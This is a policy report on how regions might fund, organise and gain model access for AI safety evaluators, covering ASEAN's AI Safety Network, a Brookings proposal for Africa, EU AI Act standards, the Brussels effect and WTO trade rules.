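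That leaves technical reputation and relations with Washington, and the UK had the advantage in both. The evidence that reputation mattered is fairly good. The Decoder points out that Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so it was willing to cooperate in general. It argues that Europe lacked a counterpart that could work at the same technical level. Law made a similar point when he called the AI Office an unknown quantity and the UK institute a proven one. Staff numbers don't explain the difference, because the AI Office had slightly more people. The UK could pay above standard government rates and had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while candidates for the AI Office took other jobs during months of paperwork.

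In September, the UK institute's reputation was not enough to get it access to Mythos 5.1, although it was as skilled as it had been in April. Anthropic has not explained why, saying only that it was working with the US government to widen access. Minval Politika reported that some British officials suspected a request from Washington, though nobody had confirmed it. The reported White House request makes that suspicion more plausible but does not prove it. OpenAI let the UK test GPT-6 Astra that same month, so the developer's own choice may also have mattered.

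With two jurisdictions and a handful of models, nobody can separate these causes with confidence. A simple way to think about it is that access to a closed American model needs two decisions:

P(access) = P(the developer agrees) × P(the US government allows it, given that the developer agrees)

A better reputation mostly raises the first probability. If a strong institute raises it from 0.3 to 0.9 and the second probability is 0.5, the chance of access triples from 0.15 to 0.45, but it cannot exceed 0.5 however skilled the institute is. The same reasoning applies to closed models from China or any other country, except that a different government makes the second decision.

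### What a new regional institute could acquire

A new institute in Southeast Asia or Africa could build a technical reputation, though it would take years. It could start without access to closed models by publishing careful tests of models with public weights. It could also offer developers tests they lack. Kenya's fraud tasks exposed a weakness that the Network's other members might never have looked for, and a developer may want such tests before it sells a model in East Africa. Specialising in this way is a more realistic route to access than copying the UK's hacking tests.

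Legal power is much harder to acquire. The EU's institutions could pass a law that binds all members, and the AI Office enforces it. ASEAN, however, decides by consensus, and its AI body is only a platform for cooperation. Individual ASEAN members could pass national laws requiring developers to allow testing, and let a shared institute carry out the tests. But a developer might leave a small market rather than comply, and local businesses would then lose access to the model.

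Countries reduce that risk by joining their markets. ASEAN has more people than the EU, but its people spend far less, and developers will look at spending. A region's influence also depends on its members making the same demand. If Indonesia required access for testers and Vietnam promised companies that it never would, developers could ignore Indonesia more easily. For poorer regions, public purchasing may be a better tool than a general ban. A group of health ministries could refuse to buy any model that their evaluators have not tested, without stopping anyone else from using it.

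An institute can do very little about relations with Washington, which depend on trade, defence and the personal views of presidents. Regional membership may make access harder to get, because if the US distrusts one member, it may object to sharing a model with a body that answers to all of them. A national institute in a state that Washington trusts could then get access where a regional one could not, which is a reason not to handle this task regionally. The national institute could share its conclusions with neighbouring states if the terms of access allow it.

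Regions could also ask for access to findings instead of models. A warning with enough technical detail would be more useful to most hospitals than a chance to test the model. The UK's offer in November to open its institute's expertise to other countries might provide such findings. But in September the UK had no findings of its own on Mythos 5.1 to share, so a region that relied on the UK would have depended on the US, as the UK did.

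### Staff without access, and access without staff

Critics of new institutes can use these events to argue that a much smaller regional institute has little hope of getting access to important models, because the UK, with the best-funded institute, was unable to access one. They can add that a regional institute would spend public money on experts who learn about new models from the same company announcements as everyone else.

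This objection is sound for pre-release tests of closed American models. A region whose only aim is to test the next Mythos before release should not count on succeeding. But the objection does not rule out the rest of an evaluator's work. Local experts can test models with public weights, probe public AI services in their own languages, audit the systems that ministries buy, and judge whether another institute's warning applies to local hospitals and banks. A foreign order could still disrupt some of this work, because public AI services can disappear overnight, as Fable 5 did.

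Advocates often reply that access is useless without competent staff, and the UK's experience supports them. In December, its institute described Zero Energy, a test that simulates the network of a fictional company with valuable research. The test took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and the institute described its results as a lower bound on the models' abilities. A team that received the same model with no test ready would have spent the whole pre-release period building one.

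Even good evaluators with full access could not answer every question. The UK institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would defeat well-defended systems, and the simulated company in the December test had no human defenders. A government with poor evaluators might take such a result as proof that its real networks would be compromised within five hours, or dismiss it because the test was artificial. Avoiding both mistakes takes people who understand how the test worked.

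Skilled staff and access to models are each much more useful with the other, so the order in which a region seeks them matters. Training evaluators takes years, while a government can grant or remove access quickly. A region that waits for access before hiring will be unprepared when access comes. The Decoder asks what Europe would do if the next model like Mythos came from a company such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. In that case, a region with skilled staff and enough computing power could start testing on the first day without needing permission, but criminals with similar skills could do the same.

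## Can a region afford its own evaluators, and how should it organise them?

A region that hires evaluators before it has access to closed models may pay them for years before it gets the full benefit. The cost is small compared with that of data centres but still large for many ministries, and it varies several-fold depending on how the region organises the work.

### What existing institutes cost

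Published budget figures are rough. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin, puts the US centre's budget at $15 million a year and the UK institute's at almost $90 million, without giving a source for either figure. A month later, the Associated Press gave $10 million for the US centre and about eight times as much for the UK institute. Exchange rates or different budget years could explain the small gap between the British figures. The American figures are proportionally further apart, so it is safest to put the US centre's budget between $10 million and $15 million.

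Other institutes are harder to compare. Singapore's institute gets about $9 million a year if its $37 million covers four years. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they also enforce the AI Act, so its headcount is a poor guide to the cost of testing.

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, so its budget comes to at most $800,000 to $900,000 for each of them. That sum also has to cover computing, premises and all other staff. A team in Nairobi or Manila could pay lower salaries, but it would pay about the same for graphics processors.

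A country does not need a large AI industry to justify a large evaluator. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from a British developer. Most of the models the UK tests come from abroad, yet it spends several times as much on testing as the US does.

The Africa AI Council wants $9 billion for data centres. An evaluator with a budget of $10 million would cost about 0.1% of that each year. The $9 billion is an estimate of need rather than available funding, but a continent that could raise even a tenth of it could afford an evaluator. It is harder to know whether governments would choose to pay for one.

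### What pooling saves

Much of an evaluator's cost is fixed. Core engineers, secure computers and testing software cost about the same however many countries use the results. The UK institute, for example, spent five months building its simulated company network and can now run the same test on one model after another. Other costs rise with each added language or sector, because somebody has to translate prompts, write local questions and grade answers.

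A region can roughly estimate the cost of evaluating models in one language from the Network's multilingual exercise. Putting a full set of 699 prompts to two models produces 1,398 answers. If three people each spend five minutes grading every answer, one round takes about 350 hours. Four rounds a year take about 1,400 hours, which would cost $42,000 at $30 an hour. The grading time and hourly wage are guesses. Translation, new local questions and a part-time coordinator might bring the total to $100,000 a year.

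A hypothetical region has ten states, each with two languages that no neighbour shares. A core team costs $3 million a year: $1.5 million for 15 staff, $1 million for computing, and $500,000 for secure premises and tools. States that work together also pay for meetings, interpreters and contracts.

| Arrangement | Core teams | 20 languages | Coordination | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
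| Ten separate institutes | $30m | $2m | None | $32m |
| Network in which three states have core teams | $9m | $2m | $1m | $12m |
| One regional institute | $3m | $2m | $1m | $6m |
| One state's institute tests for all ten | $3m | $2m | $0.5m | $5.5m |

The languages cost $2 million in every row, so the whole saving comes from the core teams. If F is the cost of a national core team, R the cost of a shared one, C the cost of coordination and n the number of states, a regional institute is cheaper than separate ones whenever

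R + C < nF

A shared institute would probably need more than 15 people. But even if its core cost three times as much as a national institute's, the total would be $12 million, far below $32 million.

Advocates should be careful with that comparison, because most of the ten states would never build an institute alone. A fairer comparison is with paying a neighbour that already has one. Covering the other nine states this way would cost about $2.3 million a year for 18 languages and the contracts, compared with $5.8 million for a new regional institute. The extra $3.5 million, or about $390,000 per state, mainly buys a say over what the institute tests. That may be good value if the neighbour would refuse to examine its own companies, but not if it would run any reasonable test on request.

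States also have to keep paying. In the example, an equal share of the regional institute's cost is $600,000 per member, rising to $750,000 if the two poorest members pay nothing. Since anyone can read published results, other members may be tempted to stop paying too.

Pooling evaluators saves less money on audits of systems in use. An auditor who has examined one ministry's welfare program must still study the next ministry's records and laws and consult its staff, repeating much of the work. A shared team could reuse its methods, but each audit would still be expensive.

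### Four designs

A region can create one institute, link national bodies, rely on a lead state to serve its neighbours, or build on a university hub. The costs below continue the invented example. The university figure assumes a small $1 million core team, five languages and no secure facility, so it covers much less work than the other figures.

| Design | Speed | Authority | Yearly cost | Likely failure |
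| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One regional institute | Slow, because members must agree on its site, money and tasks | Whatever members give it by treaty or law | $6m | Members stop paying, or agree only on harmless tests |
| Network of national bodies | Quick to announce, slow to equip | Each body keeps its powers at home | $12m | Meetings replace testing |
| Lead state | Fast if the institute exists | Full at home, none next door | $5.5m | The lead state's priorities come first |
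| University hub | Fast | None | $1.5m | The grant ends, or officials ignore the findings |

None of the designs guarantees that the people with technical skill will also have legal power. Lee and Hedlin describe this problem in China, where several ministries and agencies share broad authority over technology companies but some lack technical capacity. Many of the most experienced specialists work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. If a very powerful state has this problem, a regional institute that answers to ten governments is likely to have it too. Shared specialists working under national regulators would again be the simplest remedy.

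The lead-state and university designs can start soonest because they use staff who already work together, but they leave other governments with the least control. A region could begin with either and add a joint board later, though a lead state that has paid for everything may be reluctant to share control.

### ASEAN AI Safe

ASEAN chose a network, which its digital ministers endorsed in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a release from the agency that hosted the work. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration that October.

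The declaration gives the network modest tasks. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. It will also support ASEAN's senior digital officials and their working group on AI governance. It is voluntary and non-binding. Neither CADE nor MyDIGITAL lists model testing among its functions, so AI Safe might not evaluate models even if it were fully staffed.

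The leaders asked ministers to define how the network would operate and how to fund it sustainably, and asked Malaysia to coordinate the next steps and return with a formal proposal. The declaration also names civil-society groups as partners, alongside companies, universities and foreign governments, but CADE reports no seats or votes for the civil-society groups.

ASEAN's members can accept binding rules when they want to. In November 2026, they signed a digital economy agreement that Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, described as legally binding and region-wide. A trade agreement offers each member a larger market, which may make binding commitments easier to accept. Still, the agreement suggests that AI Safe is voluntary as much because members wanted it to be as because of limits on what ASEAN can do.

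The network's opening date has slipped. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) gave early 2026 for the first rollout. By December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave only the year. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports. On 18 July, nearly nine months after the declaration, the network still did not formally exist, but Kao, ASEAN's secretary-general, said it would be formally established within the year.

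The November summit in Manila was an obvious occasion to open AI Safe's Kuala Lumpur secretariat. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*, an aggregator's summary compiled partly by AI, lists agreements on scams, digital trade and space, and reports a new Japan–ASEAN partnership on AI safety and security. Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026), from the Vietnamese service of a Russian state news agency, also covers the partnership. Neither mentions AI Safe, so the secretariat was probably not working by December 2026. This inference is weak, because a news report can easily leave out a small office.

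The leaders' main AI declaration in Manila promotes the use of AI by small businesses and asks members to strengthen voluntary governance frameworks, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, plans to continue that work with shared AI tools and easier movement of data across borders. A year devoted to adoption could help AI Safe, because more businesses would need to know which tools are safe, but safety would have to compete with adoption for the attention of the same officials.

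### The Brookings proposal for Africa

In May 2025, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025). The plan gives the regional body more to do and proposes that the Africa AI Council proceed in two steps.

The Council would first convene a temporary working group of African experts already in the field. The group would develop a common African position, advise the Council and represent it in international meetings. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that deployed models meet safety standards and to study how AI risks appear in particular African countries. The task force would also help states build their own units. As those units matured, the task force would become a forum where they exchange methods.

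Wiaterek and colleagues argue that pooling is faster and uses resources better. They write that existing proposals for building national AI governance take 12 to 24 months or longer, and that many African states lack the capacity to act sooner. A single group could start work while states develop their national plans.

Their argument about resources is plausible, although they give no cost figures. In the invented example, a regional institute costs less than a fifth as much as ten national ones. The saving would be smaller if most of those states had no plans to build their own.

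The claim about speed has weaker support. In January 2025, ASEAN's ministers endorsed AI Safe and India announced its national institute. AI Safe still awaited formal establishment in July 2026, and India's institute was still pending that October. Regional bodies have to negotiate with many governments, but a national institute can also stall inside one ministry. The University of Cape Town and its partner didn't wait for any government, and opened their safety hub less than five months after the Brookings brief appeared. The working group Wiaterek and colleagues propose might be nearly as quick to set up, because it needs only a list of experts and the Council's approval, while a permanent task force also needs a host and a budget.

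They also overstate one reason for urgency by describing Africa as excluded from the international network of safety institutes, since Kenya is a member. A regional group could still collect other African governments' questions and pass them to Kenya's institute.

It is unclear whether the Council has convened the working group. Safety is not among the Council's themes, though a working group could fit under governance. Wiaterek and colleagues had expected the Council to avoid positions that relied heavily on regulation. They do not discuss the risk that a task force under the Council could end up judging products made by its supervisors' companies, since the Council includes executives of Google and Microsoft. They ask for the working group to have enough independence to collaborate widely, but the task force would need stronger protection, such as a rule that Council members cannot delay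 or edit a report about their own companies' products.

### Whether national institutes should come first

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued at the India summit in February 2026 that regional cooperation rests on strong national institutions. This makes practical sense, because a regional institute's warning about a medical chatbot is of little use if nobody in the health ministry can understand or act on it.

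Malaysia has since announced its own AI Safety Institute to carry out assessments, testing and red-teaming, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* on the technology site Lowyat.NET. The government wants the institute to make Malaysia a regional hub. Unlike AI Safe, as summaries describe it, the institute would do testing, but it would answer only to Malaysia.

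In October 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, called on every nation to build a minimum safety infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys its AI models (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*). He cited Singapore's institute as an example to follow. It develops tests for data leaks, cyber threats, fraud and harmful content, and checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English.

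Few poor states could copy that institute. Chua and colleagues found little capacity to govern AI in Myanmar and Timor-Leste, and the first specialists such a country trains may leave for better-paid jobs. Telling these countries to build national capacity first could leave them without any protection for many years. A regional institute could also worsen the shortage by hiring the only qualified person in a ministry. Fixed-term postings, after which staff return home, would reduce that risk.

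The two views conflict less if "institution" is defined more precisely. A state needs somebody who can read a warning and an authority that can act on it, but it doesn't need its own engineers and secure computers. Suppose each of the ten states in the example employs a contact team of three people at $50,000 per person. The teams would add $1.5 million, bringing the total cost of a regional institute to $7.5 million, still less than a quarter of the cost of ten separate institutes. The region would build the shared testing core while each state builds its own capacity to respond.

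The best starting point depends on what a region already has. In Southeast Asia, Singapore has a working institute and Malaysia is planning one, so the region's cheapest next step is probably to have these two run tests that their neighbours choose. AI Safe could collect the requests and publish the results. In Africa, Kenya's institute and the Cape Town hub could do the same on a smaller scale. A new regional institute makes more sense where no member has a team, or where neighbours do not trust the member that has one.

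### How regional bodies go wrong

Regional evaluators can fail in several ways without closing, and outsiders can often see the signs in what they publish.

An evaluator without access to closed models will publish only on models with public weights or on services already open to the public. This is a failure only if its founders promised to test models before release, or if the evaluator presents a company's own claims as independent findings.

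A staff shortage is evident when an institute holds meetings and publishes guidelines but produces no test results. Long vacancies are an earlier sign. India advertised for a director 16 months after it announced its institute, and the US centre had no permanent head in November 2026. Members of a coordinating body such as AI Safe could judge it by whether it produces something they use, since test results would be the wrong measure. For example, ASEAN's narcotics centre publishes an annual drug monitoring report. An annual report on AI fraud in the region would need only a few analysts and would quickly show whether members were sending in their data.

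Outside money is normal for regional bodies and can pay for work that members would neglect. In the chair's statement from its May summit, ASEAN (2026) thanked outside governments and international organisations, as well as its own members, for contributing to the projects and operations of its mine action centre. The danger depends on which costs donors cover. If one donor pays 60% of the example institute's $6 million budget and then withdraws, the remaining $2.4 million does not cover the core team. If each member instead pays $400,000 to fund the core team and coordination, and donors pay for the languages, a withdrawal ends some tests but leaves the engineers in place.

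AI Safe will probably attract several outside partners. Neither news report gives a budget for the Japanese partnership. Malaysia also wants closer ASEAN–China cooperation on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Having several donors is safer than having one, but each may want its own methods or priorities. A research programme that changes whenever a new grant arrives, or never examines models from a donor's country, would be a sign of trouble.

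Control by the host state is harder to prove, because any host supplies buildings, many of the staff and often the first director. Malaysia led the AI Safe project, took on drafting its operating proposal, and is to host the secretariat while building a national institute with regional ambitions. This is not evidence of abuse, and the network might not exist without a willing host. The warning signs would be reports that avoid criticising the host's ministries and companies, or test requests from neighbours that are never acted on. Members could guard against both by publishing every request with the date it arrived, choosing the director from a different country each term, and setting a deadline after which results become public without the host's approval.

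## Should regions write their own AI safety standards?

A region with its own AI evaluators can use other people's tests and pass marks or write its own. Regional standards can cost far more than the evaluators do, because every company that sells in the region may have to pay to meet them.

### From a legal duty to a certificate

Laws on AI usually state duties in general terms. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a page from two European standards organisations. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot tell from the word "appropriate" how many mistakes the software may make.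 It gets an answer in four steps (the details of the standard here are invented):

1. The law sets the duty to be accurate.
2. A technical standard makes the duty specific. It might tell the company to run the software on 2,000 past applications and compare the error rates for men and women.
3. Somebody runs that test on the software.
4. A certificate, or a declaration that the company signs itself, records the result.

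A region can act on any of these steps without controlling the others. ASEAN has no counterpart to the AI Act, but its members could agree on one test for hiring software, and each could cite it in its own laws or purchasing rules. They could also adopt a foreign standard and change only the test material, so that the 2,000 applications come from Jakarta and Manila instead of Lyon. The standard would be voluntary unless a law or buyer required it.

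A standard also does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will test a system. The AI Act lets companies check most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves and declare that the systems comply. Independent bodies check some others, including certain biometric systems and AI in many medical devices.

### The EU's standards and their delays

The EU uses harmonised standards for the second step. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Its members come from companies, universities and civil society, and they apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission checks each finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

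That citation creates a legal presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities must then prove that a company following the standard has broken the law, instead of the company having to prove that it complies. A carelessly written standard can therefore do harm, because a company that follows it has a good defence even if the standard omits a hazard.

The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The table draws mainly on the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, and on Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

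| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission sets a new one of August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedures and aim to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postpones the duties on high-risk systems |
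| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | The duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | The duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

EN 18286 covers a company's quality management, meaning how it assigns responsibilities, keeps records and monitors its systems after sale. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. The standard does not specify how accurate hiring software has to be. The other standards were still in development in October 2026.

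To speed up the work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, since a small group is faster partly because fewer people can object.

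The late standards also delayed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites them as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and gave AI in regulated products another year to comply.

The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards aren't ready, and companies would then have to interpret the law for themselves.

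By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which offers a practical way to comply but no presumption of conformity. The AI Office can still enforce the underlying duties.

One of the code's commitments requires developers to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance, and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a separate report from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, interprets this commitment and includes a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. So even in the region with the most developed AI law, developers of frontier models work from a code and guidance, with no harmonised standard.

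### Local law, values and speed

The best-documented reason for a regional standard is that an existing international one does not fit the region's law. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The European Commission prefers international standards where possible, but found that this standard's goals and definitions did not match the AI Act's requirements for quality management. It therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

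This reason applies only if a region has its own rules on quality management that the international standard could conflict with. ASEAN or the African Union could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 now and write a different standard later if their members passed laws that needed it.

Advocates also want standards to reflect local values, and the AI Act refers repeatedly to fundamental rights, which is unusual in EU product law. But a regional committee does not automatically represent the people of its region. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argues that the Act's real rule-making would happen in standardisation, and warns that industrial lobbying could shift the standards away from the law's requirements. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that these standards have almost the force of law, yet private bodies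 write them without democratic debate.

The objection has reached the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. A complainant to her office had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the mix of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A region that writes standards to protect its own values should therefore pay for patients' groups, unions and rights lawyers to attend, because companies will send people anyway.

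Another common argument is that regions can act while global talks stall. The EU's experience counts against this for formal standards. The first citation came almost three and a half years after the Commission's request and nearly three years after ISO and IEC published their management standard. The comparison is a little unfair, because a standard that creates legal rights needs more careful checking than one that companies adopt voluntarily.

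The code of practice took under a year to draft, so a region can move quickly if it accepts weaker legal force. A code is probably the better model for a region with few experts. A short one with a few tests attached could be in use while a full standard was still in committee, and its drafters could correct it after the first year.

### The Brussels effect

The EU also hopes to influence rules abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same costs.

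Bradford's theory has five conditions, and the EU meets them unevenly for AI:

| Condition | The EU and AI |
| --- | --- |
| A large market | Met: few companies want to give up so many well-off customers |
| The capacity to write and enforce rules | Partly met: the AI Office has staff and powers, but nearly all the standards are late |
| The will to be strict | Partly met: the AI Act is demanding, but the EU has postponed many of its duties |
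| Targets that cannot escape by moving | Mostly met: the Act covers systems sold in the EU, wherever the company is based |
| A product that is costly to split into versions | Depends on the rule |

The last condition matters most for frontier models. Because training a large model is so expensive, a developer will rarely train a second one for Europe, and a European rule about training data would probably affect the model everywhere. Filters, warning labels and access are much easier to vary by country, though even access is sometimes hard to divide. After the US order on foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, but it later gave Mythos 5 to some organisations and not others.

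Few other regions could expect a similar effect, because most lack the EU's spending power and have no common authority to enforce an AI law. Influence abroad is therefore a reason for the EU to write its own standards, but only a weak reason for Africa or Southeast Asia to do the same.

The European Parliament's resolution *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (20 May 2026) called for promoting the AI Act as an international benchmark. It also called for a worldwide minimum of protection against the most serious risks, with a smaller coalition of like-minded partners moving faster towards higher standards. Two months later, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which makes it harder to persuade other countries to adopt the Act as a benchmark.

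Bradford herself does not expect European rules to be adopted everywhere. In her later book on digital regulation, she considers an end to the conflict between the American, Chinese and European models as unlikely as the dominance of any one of them. Raustiala, in *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World*, agrees that continued conflict is more likely.

### Whose rules Southeast Asian states adopt

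Southeast Asia is a useful test because the US, China and the EU all seek influence there. In October 2023, Reuters saw a draft of ASEAN's voluntary guide to AI ethics and governance. Its report, published in The Star as *S-E Asia countries opt for business-friendly AI rules* (2023), called the guide a setback to the EU's push for other countries to align with its stricter rules. The Brussels effect had at least not led ASEAN to copy the AI Act before it became law.

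China has not persuaded ASEAN to copy its approach either. ASEAN welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which stresses state sovereignty, but also adopted a joint statement with the US on safe and trustworthy AI. In a memo on geopolitics and data rules in the region, Lee (2026) calls this hedging. Welcoming two rival statements commits a government to very little, so the rules its agencies enforce are better evidence of who influences it.

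In The Diplomat's *China Isn't Winning the Digital Order* (August 2026), Ilaria Carrozza argues that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines buy Chinese equipment but take their rules mainly from international bodies and the West. According to a summary by the news agency IANS, Indonesia's cyber agency bases its guidance on ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Malaysia's approach to cybersecurity grew out of UN talks, and the country gets training from Canadian firms and EU programmes.

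According to IANS, the Philippines modelled its Data Privacy Act on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That can't be quite right, because the Philippine act dates from 2012 and the GDPR from 2016. The model must have been the EU's older data protection directive. The example still supports Carrozza's main point, and it suggests that a European law can influence other countries long before it reaches its final form.

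Carrozza's two explanations are that officials distrust Chinese platforms and that technical standards are hard to replace once banks and telephone companies have built their systems around them. The difficulty of replacing standards favours whoever writes a workable one first. In AI, that has often been ISO rather than a regional body.

Her evidence covers only three of ASEAN's 11 members and mostly concerns cybersecurity and data protection, where Western standards had a head start of many years. It shows that these countries tend to borrow from international bodies, but whether they will do so for AI is uncertain. She writes that the outcome is most in doubt for AI governance.

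If it does, a region could gain more influence by joining international committees than by writing a rival standard. Joining can be cheap. StandICT.eu, a programme the Commission supports, has paid more than 900 European experts over €7 million in total to take part in standards work, an average of less than €8,000 each. At that rate, ASEAN could support 50 experts for about €400,000, though travel to distant meetings might raise the cost.

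### Competition towards laxer and stricter rules

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract firms or investment, or to spread their own rules abroad. If two neighbours want the same AI company, each may loosen its rules to undercut the other, until both have weaker protection than they would have chosen alone.

Competition can also lead to stricter rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the US, and carmakers built cleaner cars to sell in such a large market. Once they had paid for the new designs, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere, and other states followed. Bradford's theory builds on this idea.

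Within ASEAN, the clearest competition is over tax. Vietnam Investment Review, which relays an analysis by the Hinrich Foundation, reports these offers to technology investors:

- Vietnam taxes company profits at 10% for the first 15 years, compared with a normal rate of 20%.
- Thailand offers AI companies full foreign ownership, easier work permits and up to eight years without tax.
- Indonesia offers tax breaks of up to 20 years for AI and data centres.

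The article argues that rival concessions weaken each government's bargaining power. That is probably true of tax, but none of these offers lowers a safety standard. The amounts also suggest that testing costs would rarely decide where a company invests. A company in Vietnam with a taxable profit of $100 million a year would save $10 million a year from the lower rate, so a safety test costing $0.5 million would hardly change its choice.

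Some regulatory restrictions do move investment across borders. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it lacked land, water and energy, and Malaysia then became a more popular place to build them. But that restriction applied to buildings in one country, whereas a standard for AI products can apply wherever the customers are, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centre. The greater danger is that a company refuses to sell in a small market with strict standards and the government then drops them.

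In July 2026, the EU postponed duties on high-risk AI systems but banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus cites delays and the burden on companies, and its recitals state that protection will not fall. Two months earlier, Parliament's resolution had warned that premature or excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, so fear of foreign rivals may have influenced the postponement. Together, these cases are good evidence of competition for AI investment but weak evidence of a race to lower safety standards.

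### What trade law allows

Standards can also keep foreign products out, so the World Trade Organization (WTO) limits them. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that needs a technical regulation (a binding rule on a product's characteristics) must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. The agreement contains similar duties for tests and voluntary standards.

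Governments may depart from an international standard if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The agreement gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples of why a standard might not work. It lists national security, human health and safety, and the prevention of deception among the legitimate aims, but also allows for aims it doesn't list. If a government's rule follows the international standard and serves one of the listed aims, the rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade.

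In 2002, the EU lost a case under this article. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while the international standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a description. Peru had the burden of proof and showed that the international standard would have protected consumers well enough. The case suggests that a government that prefers its own standard needs evidence that the international one fails.

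A region could probably justify testing AI systems in its own languages. An international standard that tested chatbots only in English would not protect someone who asks for medical advice in Kiswahili. A separate regional test for hacking ability would be harder to defend, because that ability is the same everywhere.

It is unclear how much the agreement applies to AI. It covers goods, such as a medical device with AI inside, but a chatbot used over the internet may count as a service under other trade rules. Enforcement is also weak, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing. The agreement may be more useful as a forum, since governments already notify its committee of AI rules and raise concerns there, a process that *Navigating the AI Frontier* reviews. Azevedo (2025) examines whether this openness, together with the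 duty to use international standards, could make AI rules less fragmented.

### What separate tests cost small firms

Trade law aside, separate standards make companies repeat work. Take five jurisdictions that each require their own safety test of the same medical chatbot. As an illustration with invented prices, each test costs $0.5 million:

5 × $0.5 million = $2.5 million

Now suppose that the five agree on one common test, and each adds a small local part, such as questions in its own languages, for $0.05 million:

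$0.5 million + 5 × $0.05 million = $0.75 million

The company saves $1.75 million, or 70%. The common test remains cheaper as long as the average local part costs less than $0.4 million.

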